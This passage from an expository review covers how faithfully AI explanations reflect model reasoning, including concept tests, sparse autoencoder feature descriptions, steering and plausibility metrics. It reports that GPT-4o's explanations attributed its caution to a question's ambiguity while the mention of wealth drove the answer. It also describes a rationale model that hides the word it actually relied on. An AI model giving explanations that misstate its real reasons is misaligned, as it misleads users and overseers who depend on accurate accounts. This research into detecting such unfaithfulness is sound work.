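| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
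| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual questions show what the explanations left out. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made it cautious, perhaps because of safety training, but its explanations attributed the caution to the question's ambiguity.

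Correlated concepts can still distort the test when the tester removes a concept instead of replacing it. In one medical question, a patient was anorexic, thought herself fat and refused meals. Deleting the word "anorexic" may have little effect on the answer, because a model can infer the condition from the rest. The concept then seems unimportant, and an explanation that cites it seems unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider it less serious when a new value replaces the old one. But in the medical questions they removed concepts without replacing them, so some of the low scores there may be due more to the test than to the explanations.

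Replacing one value in a record and keeping the others can produce impossible cases, as deletion tests can. When Mayne and colleagues did this with their own data, they got a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They therefore prefer pairs of existing records, but the features in those records are still correlated.

They also calculated their gain on social bias questions that they had edited with a version of this method that required the results to be possible. The gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each model in the main study. This drop would be expected if much of the explanations' gain came from correlated features. But the gain was also low on the driving dilemmas, so the subject matter could be the reason.

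### Letting correlated concepts follow

Changing one concept while keeping the others fixed measures its direct effect. Matton and colleagues chose this measure because they expect an explanation to cite the concepts that influenced the answer directly, not those that only influenced other concepts. Changing one concept and letting everything that depends on it change too measures its total effect. In the loan case, "low income" can count as an influence on the answer by one measure and not by the other.

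| How the tester raises a low income | Fall in the refusal rate | Verdict on "low income" |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the form and keeps the postcode | 0 points | False |
| Lets the postcode follow, if income decides where people live | 90 points | Largely correct |
| Lets the postcode follow, if parents' wealth decides both | 0 points | False |

The lender's model is the same in every row, but the 90 points in the second row depend on the assumption that income alone accounts for the link with postcode. A total effect, like the credit that DAG-SHAP gives to income, depends on the town as well as the model. It is useful for studying how poorer people fare with this lender, but the direct effect is the better reference for judging whether an explanation correctly describes how the model uses the form.

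Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use total effects to test explanation methods. For each of three datasets, they wrote the equations that determine the concepts, so they didn't have to guess how the concepts influence one another. GPT-4o then turned each resulting set of values into a text. The datasets consist of interviews with nurses about violence at work, patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and job applicants' personal statements.

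In the nurse interviews, one equation assigns the department:

department = round(0.5 × sex + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

Men have the value 1 and women 0, and the result is limited to the range 0 to 3. For example, a male nurse whose race has the value 0 and whose noise term is 0.8 gets 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. To create the counterfactual, the researchers change the nurse's sex and keep the noise. The result is then 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. GPT-4o writes the interview again from the new values, with the same template and background details.

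If a model now predicts a different risk of violence, the benchmark attributes the whole change to sex, even if the model responded only to the department. A method that also attributes the change to sex would therefore score well on this benchmark but badly in a test of direct effects. Toker and colleagues argue that their equations needn't match the real world, since they only want to know how concepts affect the model. That holds for direct effects, but for total effects, removing sex from the equation for department could change the correct answer even if the model stayed the same.

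The study tested eight methods on five models. All eight estimate the effects of concepts from outside the model, without asking it to explain itself. The best method searched a collection of texts for ones similar to the original but with the desired value of the concept, then compared the model's predictions. It put the effects of two changes in the right order 74% of the time and had an average error of 0.34, where 0 is perfect. Having a language model rewrite the text did much worse, at 49% and 0.55, although an earlier benchmark had favoured that approach. People had written that benchmark's reference texts by making small edits, which a language model can easily imitate.

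The researchers also compared instructions for the rewriting. In the paper's table of results, telling the language model to keep all other concepts fixed did slightly better than telling it to let dependent concepts change, with an average error of 0.54 against 0.57 and 58% of pairs in the right order against 54%. The paper nevertheless describes the second instruction as the best. The table's result is surprising when the references are total effects. Letting dependent concepts change required the language model to predict how they would respond, and wrong predictions may have added more error than leaving those concepts unchanged. The comparison covered one dataset and three models.

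Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responds to sex, race and age. They report that GPT-4o responds weakly, probably because of its post-training. Their figures mostly support this, but in the nurse interviews GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models. The weak responses are also hard to interpret. In the personal statements, sex affects an applicant's quality only through education, work experience and similar concepts, which change along with it. A weak response could mean that GPT-4o ignores the applicant's sex or that it gives little weight to the changes in education and experience. To find out which, a tester would have to change the applicant's sex but not the rest of their history.

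## Descriptions of what a network's internal units respond to

Changing a model's input can show which features affect its output, but not what happens inside the model. To study that, researchers write short descriptions of what the model's internal units respond to. If two concepts tend to occur in the same texts, a unit's description can name the wrong one and still predict the unit's behaviour well.

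### Neurons, learned features and their descriptions

A neuron is a part of a network that computes a single number, its activation, from the input. In a language model, each neuron has an activation for every token. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of neurons, so many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull these combinations apart. It turns a list of activations, h, into a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h:

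h ≈ b + Dz

Each entry of z is the strength of one learned feature, D holds each feature's activation pattern, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild h accurately with few non-zero entries in z. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this goal from recovering the concepts that the model represents. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call both neurons and learned features "units", which avoids confusion with the features of an input.

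To describe a unit, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what those texts have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to sentences about childhood memories and careers and is described as "Personal experiences or opinions". Researchers score a description by how well another language model can use it to predict the unit's activations on a text, much as an observer in a simulatability test predicts a model's answers. When OpenAI researchers did this for GPT-2 XL in 2023, only about 1,000 of its 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect.

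### A unit that responds to accents

In a constructed example, a unit activates whenever a text contains an accented letter, in any language. The researchers' corpus has 1,000 short texts, and most of the accented ones are French. The texts that activate the unit most are all French, so a language model describes the unit as responding to French.

| Kind of text | Original corpus | Separating corpus |
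|---|---|---|
| French with accents | 190 | 250 |
| French without accents | 10 | 250 |
| Spanish with accents | 10 | 250 |
| Other text without accents | 790 | 250 |

Precision is the share of texts matching the description that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating texts that match the description. In the original corpus, 200 texts are French, 200 activate the unit, and 190 are French and activate it, so precision and recall are both 190/200 = 0.95. In the separating corpus, both are 250/500 = 0.5. Half of the texts there activate the unit, so knowing that a text is French doesn't help predict whether it will activate the unit. The description "accented letters" would score 1 on both measures in both corpora.

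Suppose a unit responds to accented letters, but its explanation is "French". Accented Spanish lowers the explanation's recall because it activates the unit without being French. Unaccented French lowers its precision because the unit doesn't respond to it, and someone who looked only at texts that activate the unit would never see those cases.

### How a unit's apparent meaning depends on the texts

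*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar problem in BERT, an early language model. A neuron could seem to respond to one simple concept in one collection of texts and to a different concept in another, when it actually encoded something much more complex. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. The paper attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow range of English sentences that each common corpus covers. The accent unit is an easier case because it has one simple meaning, which a better corpus would reveal.

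Language and script are a real example of two concepts that nearly always occur together. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, selected units that activate mainly on one language. They then rewrote the same sentences in the Latin alphabet and selected units again. Hindi in its own script, romanised Hindi with accent marks and romanised Hindi without them produced almost separate sets of units. If the original units had responded to Hindi as a language, most of them should have reappeared for the romanised text.

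Across languages, the overlap between the sets of units for native-script and romanised text was typically below 0.3, where 1 means identical sets. Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap often stayed above 0.7. The larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so they weren't simply failing to understand it. "Hindi" would therefore be a misleading description of many of these units, even if it scored well on a corpus with all its Hindi in the usual script.

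Style can be confused with content in the same way. Researchers have looked for "reasoning features" by finding units that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), inserting words typical of reasoning, such as "wait", into text without reasoning significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the candidate features. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, another version of the work, shallow cues like these can explain most of the candidates.

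A feature can also fail to respond to nearly everything its description covers. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature with the published description "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to match that description didn't activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

### Which scores detect a wrong description

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring measures by corrupting correct labels for a concept. The Missing Labels Test randomly removes half of the labels, which imitates a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which imitates a description that is too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

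The correct description of the accent unit shows why precision and recall each fail one test. In the original corpus, 200 texts contain accents. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of texts that both have the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Labelled texts | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 with accents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 100 of them | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
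| All 200, plus 200 without accents | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The researchers ran both tests on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly and on real units from image and language models. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests.

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passed both | F1 score, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) |
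| Failed with missing labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, difference in mean activation |
| Failed with extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, Pearson correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Failed both | Accuracy, Spearman correlation on either kind of sample |
| Inconclusive | WPMI (a score based on mutual information), inverse AUPRC |

Most failures occurred because many units activate on few texts and many concepts are rare. If a unit activates on one text in 10,000, doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.99%. A top-and-random sample, in which half the texts are strong activators and half are random, has a related weakness because the random half rarely includes texts that fit an overly general description but don't activate the unit.

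Some recent studies still use measures that failed. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores descriptions of at most 20 words by Spearman correlation. It has a language model sort documents into groups by activation, so the large number of inactive texts that caused the failures may affect its results less. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses AUC on up to 50 activating and 50 random inactive texts. In the original French corpus, 50 random inactive texts would include no unaccented French about half the time. The study also adds harder negatives, which are inactive texts on which a similar feature does activate. For the accent unit, these could include unaccented French if another unit responded to French.

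Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and choosing a measure that passed them doesn't solve the problem of correlated concepts. In the original corpus, "French" has an F1 score of 0.95, an IoU of 0.90 and a Pearson correlation of 0.94, but in the separating corpus these fall to 0.5, 0.33 and 0. The tests change labels at random, whereas a correlated concept differs from the right one only on particular texts, which the evaluator has to find or write.

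*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) proposes checking a feature's description against similar features. In a set of 722 features labelled by people, 82% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". A shared label can predict well when each feature activates without showing how the features differ. McCann's proposed score tests a description on texts that activate its feature but not a similar one, and on texts that do the reverse. An accurate description should fit the first set better. McCann had not yet tested the score on automatically generated descriptions.

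A high score also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found concepts the model uses. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines were competitive with a fully trained autoencoder on four common measures.

### What activates a unit and what the unit does

All these scores concern what activates a unit. They don't measure how the unit affects the model's output, which may be very different from what activates it. The accent unit might make French words more likely, help the model spell names, or have no effect.

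Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested two ways of choosing neurons tied to Vietnamese in Llama 2 7B by setting the chosen neurons to zero. When they chose neurons that activate mainly on Vietnamese, accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.3%. When they instead traced the model's outputs back to individual neurons and chose those whose contributions were most distinctive for Vietnamese, accuracy fell to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing on a test with four options.

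But accuracy on an English test also fell, from 45.8% to 35.2%, so "Vietnamese neurons" would describe these neurons poorly. The method worked badly for Chinese. Removing the chosen neurons lowered the Chinese score from 34.7% to 33.1%, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 31.7%.

### Steering with correlated concepts

Steering means changing a unit's activation to influence the output. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering one concept affects others, and whether this depends on how strongly the concepts are correlated. They generated 382,459 sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. To correlate two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, they repeated sentences that had both. They used these data to train autoencoders and probes (simple classifiers that detect a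 concept from a model's activations). They left the two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged.

Probes identified the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well above that. Most autoencoder features were informative about only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several features. This suggested that steering such a feature would affect only that concept.

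To test this, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature most correlated with each concept and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They edited the model's activations as follows, where z′ is the list of feature strengths after the change:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This adds only the intended change to h. Replacing h with the autoencoder's reconstruction would also remove everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce, making it unclear which change affected the output. The researchers then used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept. A probe can itself rely on a correlated concept, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns, but each of these probes was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others.

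Steering usually strengthened the intended concept, but it also changed unrelated ones. Selectivity is the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on all values of the other concepts. For standard autoencoders on Pythia-70M, average selectivity was 0.29 when the correlation in the training data was 0.1, and 0.31 when it was 0.9. There are seven to nine other values, so a selectivity of 0.3 means that a typical side effect was roughly 40% as large as the intended effect. Top-K autoencoders were more selective. As the correlation increased, their selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia-70M but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma-2-2B.

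Correlation in the autoencoders' training data doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects. The experiment can't rule out correlations in the language models' own training data as a cause, because it didn't vary them. Each feature affected several concepts by itself, and steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects.

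### What a causal test adds and leaves open

Steering can show that changing a unit changes the output, which scores based on activations cannot. But concepts that occur together in the input often occur together in the output too. If turning up a unit that responds to accented letters makes a model write French, the unit may promote French directly, or it may promote an accented letter that makes French the most likely continuation. An evaluator could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the unit also promotes accented words in a Spanish text.

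Verma and colleagues took neurons specific to Hindi in its own script and replaced their activations with the neurons' averages on English text. The model switched to fluent English. This shows that the neurons influence what the model writes, but because both the language and the script changed, it doesn't show whether the neurons control the language or the script.

An edit can also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a counterexample, which Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. In a simple version, a model has two internal quantities, u and v. The value of u is 1 on French text and 0 on English text, but nothing later in the model uses it. The value of v is 0 on all ordinary text, but each unit of v would add 2 to the score for French words.

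Suppose a researcher tests the direction that combines u and v equally. Copying its value from a French text into an English one changes (u, v) from (0, 0) to (½, ½), which raises the score for French words by 1. The direction predicts French text, and editing it produces French words. But the edit works through v, which is 0 on real French text, so the model never uses this route there.

Removing a unit can also make it seem unimportant when it matters, because a backup unit can hide the effect, as a second feature can in a deletion test. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend replacing a unit's activation with naturally occurring values and testing other ways the model could produce the same output.

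## Judging explanations by expert agreement or known effects

Testing how a model responds to changes takes access and effort, so many researchers judge an explanation without checking it against the model. They instead compare it with the reasons an expert would give or with the known effects of features on the outcome.

In the loan case, suppose a credit expert would decide by income alone. One can score an explanation's match with the expert by the intersection over union of the features each names. To score its match with the true effects, one can compare its ranking of the features by importance with the true ranking, in which income comes first because the address has no effect on default. With two features, the rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if they are reversed.

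| Explanation | Match with the expert | Match with the true effects | True of the lender's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low income" | 1 | 1 | No |
| "Listed postcode" | 0 | −1 | Yes |

If the lender switched to a model that refused people based on income, the last column would reverse but the scores would stay the same. Similarly, radiologists would give a low score to a heat map that correctly showed an X-ray network relying on laterality markers.

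An expert's judgment can also differ from the true effects. An expert who wrongly believed that people in the listed postcodes were careless with money would prefer the explanation that names "postcode".

### The story a reader supplies

Even an explanation that researchers accept as faithful can mislead people about how a model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, study rationale models, in which a selector picks words for a predictor. Researchers usually count those words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else.

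In an invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it's so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it was also rewarded in training for picking the words people would pick, and people avoid giving a country as a reason. It therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on only "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

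This can work even if "disappointed" is a poor clue by itself. Suppose half of all reviews with that word are negative, since many people write "not disappointed", but 90% of those that also mention Iran are negative. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only when the review mentions Iran, the predictor learns that a review has a 90% chance of being negative when it receives that word. The predictor does use the word, but the selector has already chosen between positive and negative based on the mention of Iran.

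Jacovi and Goldberg use two ideas from psychology to describe the problem. People explain behaviour partly by tracing its causes (causal attribution) and partly by assigning intentions to whoever acted (social attribution). Someone who sees highlighted words may assume the model summarised the text and then based its decision on the summary, or that it decided first and then picked out supporting evidence. An explanation is "aligned" if the model works the way its readers assume. The explanation "disappointed" is not aligned under either assumption.

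To look for hidden signals of this kind, the researchers trained a classifier to guess a rationale model's prediction from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for one rationale model and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. These results don't prove that the predictors used the positions, but the usual definition of a faithful rationale allows them to.

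One way to keep the selection of words from covertly influencing a model's prediction is to have the model predict from the full text first. A selector then picks some words, and the system checks that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. Because the selection comes after the prediction, a reader can safely take the words as support for it.

But the check tests whether the chosen words are enough to produce the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg train the predictor partly on texts with random words removed. "Disappointed" could therefore pass even if "Iran" had determined the prediction for the full review.

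### The argument over plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation needs to be more than plausible, because a person who asks for one wants to understand the decision and may not want to be persuaded that it is right. They argue that if a system aims to persuade and its prediction is wrong, the explanation is closer to a lie than to an innocent mistake.

Plausibility is still a popular standard. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion. Defenders argue that plausible explanations are easier to understand, make a system more transparent and earn users' trust. They also say that people judge one another's explanations by plausibility, and that a plausible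 explanation suggests the model has learned sensible features or made a good prediction.

The paper accepts that plausible explanations can help people understand a decision and trust it. Its reply about transparency is the most relevant to correlated features. People judge plausibility by comparing an explanation with what they already believe, so the same explanation gets the same rating however the model works. For example, "low income" is equally plausible whether or not the lender's model uses income.

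The paper also distinguishes trust in a single decision from trust in the whole system. If a model is right 80% of the time and always gives a plausible explanation, a user who trusts plausible explanations will always follow the model and also be right 80% of the time. If the explanations were plausible only when the model was right, the same user could spot its errors and do better than the model. The paper therefore recommends measuring how well plausibility distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones, instead of trying to make every explanation plausible.

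This argument assumes the explanations are already reasonably faithful. Without that assumption, the risk is greater, because a developer could choose the method that produced the most convincing reasons, even if they didn't reflect what the model did.

### Whether explanations help analysts

Defenders of plausible explanations can still call them useful if they help people make better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether different versions of Shapley values help people assess risk. The study recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, across five datasets on subjects such as credit, maternal health and card fraud.

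Participants saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, the four features with the largest Shapley values. The values came from one of eight versions and were always shown in the same layout. For each case, participants decided whether it was risky, rated their confidence and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers estimated the effect of each version while allowing for differences between cases and between participants.

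| Version | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence | Odds of a "clear" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

For accuracy and confidence, a value of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, it means the same odds as for the average explanation. Joint-marginal values are computed by filling in each missing feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing features.

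None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Conditional values raised participants' confidence the most, although they can credit features the model ignores. The researchers regard greater confidence without a reliable gain in accuracy as a risk of automation bias, which is excessive reliance on a machine's output. However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For conditional values, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.4, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

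Participants found joint-marginal values the clearest. These values give no credit to a feature the model ignores, so in this case people preferred a version that is true to the model, but they couldn't have known that from the explanations. The usual automatic measures didn't predict their ratings either. Marginal and conditional values had the same average score on a deletion test, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

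The audit didn't measure plausibility directly, since an explanation can be clear without being convincing. It also asked participants to judge the cases and not the model. A fraud analyst might judge cases better after learning that a feature the model doesn't use is associated with fraud, so even a gain in participants' accuracy would not have shown that the explanations were faithful to the model.

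### Plausibility and correct answers

In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) examined how plausibility and faithfulness together relate to accuracy in models that answer questions about images, such as what colour an object is. They point out that if a model's explanation highlights the same objects a person would look at, this is evidence that the model reasons like a person only if the explanation is faithful.

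They tested this on computer-generated scenes that came with a record of which objects mattered for each question, and used that record in place of a person's reasons. For each answer, they measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the importance of image regions in the record and in the model's explanation. They measured faithfulness by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and used it to sort the explanations into three groups. The analysis covered 4 million predictions.

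Among the most faithful explanations, answers with the most plausible explanations had about a 90% chance of being correct, compared with about 12.5% for those with the least plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. A comparison of whole models that didn't separate explanations by faithfulness found a correlation of only 0.14 (margin of error 0.19) between average plausibility and accuracy.

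The experiment therefore supports using plausibility to judge an answer when there is separate evidence that the explanation is faithful, but not using plausibility to judge faithfulness itself. The separate evidence is limited here because the researchers measured faithfulness by replacing image regions with a fixed value, which can produce inputs unlike any in the training data.

The pattern also depends on the data. In these scenes, a model that relied on the wrong objects usually gave the wrong answer. When the data contain a reliable shortcut, a model can rely on the wrong feature and still be right, as the X-ray networks were on images from their original sources. Faithful explanations of those networks would be implausible even when the diagnoses were correct.

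Ying and colleagues also used the records of which objects were relevant to train models. Their full method rewarded a model for answering correctly from the relevant objects alone, for being uncertain when it saw only irrelevant ones, and for giving importance to the relevant objects in its explanations. They tested the models on questions where the usual links between wording and answer had changed.

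| Training | Accuracy on the changed questions | Average plausibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Answers plus agreement with the records | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| Full method | 43.8% | 22.7 |

When random records replaced the real ones, the full method reached only 33.3%, so the real records contributed to the gain. But the most accurate models had less plausible explanations than models without such training. Someone choosing among the three by plausibility would have picked the second.

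### Measuring agreement with known effects

Comparing explanations with the true effects of features avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but researchers rarely know those effects. Wang and colleagues knew them because they had written the formulas that generated their 81 simulated datasets. They ran their test because some researchers treat explanations of a model as findings about the outcome. This practice appeared in 42.5% of the whole sample of papers, but in only 16.1% of the 56 papers from leading journals.

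They used two measures. Direction alignment asks whether a feature's attribution moves the right way when the feature changes. If G is the true formula, e_j is the attribution for feature j, and x′ is the input x with only feature j changed, the measure compares the signs of

e_j(x′) − e_j(x) and G(x′) − G(x)

The score is the share of changes for which the signs match. If the true effect of a change is negligible, the attribution passes only if it barely changes. For LIME, the change in attribution is the feature's coefficient in LIME's local formula times the size of the change in the feature.

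Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the explanation and their true importance:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The researchers found the true ranking for SHAP by applying SHAP to the true formula.

If we take G to be the true chance of default, marginal Shapley values for the lender's model would score 0 on direction alignment for both features and −1 on strength alignment, the lowest possible scores. The attribution for income stays the same when an applicant's income rises, even though the chance of default falls. The attribution for postcode changes with the postcode, which has no effect on the chance of default. These values describe the model perfectly, so the low scores result from the model's use of postcode instead of income.

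The 81 datasets had 5,000 records each and varied in the number of features, the number of curved effects and interactions, and the strength of correlation. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues chose the most accurate of several kinds of model and explained it with SHAP and LIME. SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment were high on average, but both fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases, which for direction is about the same as random guessing. A researcher would not be able to tell from an explanation alone whether it was one of the bad ones.

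The effect of correlation may be larger in real data, because each simulated dataset had only one feature designed to correlate with another. In a third of the datasets, that feature was an exact copy of the other, so a model could put all the weight on either one. A faithful explanation of such a model would rank the features wrongly when judged against the true formula.

### Accuracy and agreement between models

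More accurate models generally had explanations closer to the truth. Wang and colleagues trained models with accuracies between 70% and 90%, and found that SHAP's direction alignment rose by an average of 0.104 for each 5-percentage-point increase in accuracy. But explanations could differ widely even among the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were all within 3 percentage points of one another. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another.

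Averaging the explanations of all ten models, which might cancel out such differences, didn't eliminate the very poor results. Its effect on SHAP's direction alignment is unclear, because the paper's main text reports an improvement while its appendix reports a significant decline. The appendix also reports that averaging improved LIME's strength alignment.

Differences between the models were more useful as a warning. The researchers measured how similarly the ten models ranked the features and compared this with how well the explanations matched the true formula.

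| Kind of agreement between models | Correlation with SHAP's strength alignment | Correlation with LIME's strength alignment |
|---|---|---|
| In their rankings of features | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| In their predictions | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Agreement in the rankings correlated more weakly with direction alignment, at 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. If equally accurate models rank features differently, a researcher therefore has good reason to doubt that the order of importance in any one explanation holds in the real world.

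Disagreement between models' explanations is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of correctness. If the loan form left out income, every accurate model of default would have to use the postcode, and their explanations would all name it even though it has no effect on default.

Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that might predict restaurant survival, then estimated the effects of those features with a causal inference method. An explanation that names the wrong feature of the model can still suggest a useful hypothesis.

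### When agreement is evidence of faithfulness

A small calculation can show when agreement with an expert should make a reviewer more confident that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a lender's model uses either income or postcode. Let p be the probability that it uses income, judged without looking at the explanation. An explanation method names the feature the model uses with probability r, and otherwise names the other one.

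The expert expects income, and the explanation names income. This can happen because the model uses income and the method is right, with probability pr, or because the model uses postcode and the method is wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). So

P(faithful | agrees with the expert) = pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

If the explanation names postcode instead, the same reasoning applies with p and 1 − p swapped. The results below are for a method that is right 70% of the time.

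| Probability that the model uses income | Faithful if it agrees with the expert | Faithful if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 95% |

When p is 0.5, agreement leaves the probability unchanged at 70%. For any method that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, agreement raises the probability only if p is above 0.5. The reviewer therefore needs an independent reason to think that the model uses the feature the expert would use. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the expert is right about what causes default, so the reviewer would still need such a reason if a known effect replaced the expert's opinion.

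The calculation also assumes that the method is equally reliable whichever feature the model uses. If a developer has tuned the method to match experts, it may name income every time. In that case, agreement with experts doesn't change the probability that the explanation is faithful, which remains p.

When a proxy predicts almost as well, the model's accuracy provides little support for the assumption. Better support would come from a model that receives income but no proxies for it, from training data in which a housing lottery had removed the correlation between income and postcode, or from tests that change each feature separately. For known effects, it would also be enough to meet the conditions Cheng and colleagues set out, under which a model's response to a changed feature reveals a direct cause.

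A reviewer who has tested the features separately already knows most of what the agreement was supposed to show. Agreement is more useful for testing explanation methods on models with planted features, where p is close to 1 and the share of explanations that name the planted feature estimates r for models and features of that kind.
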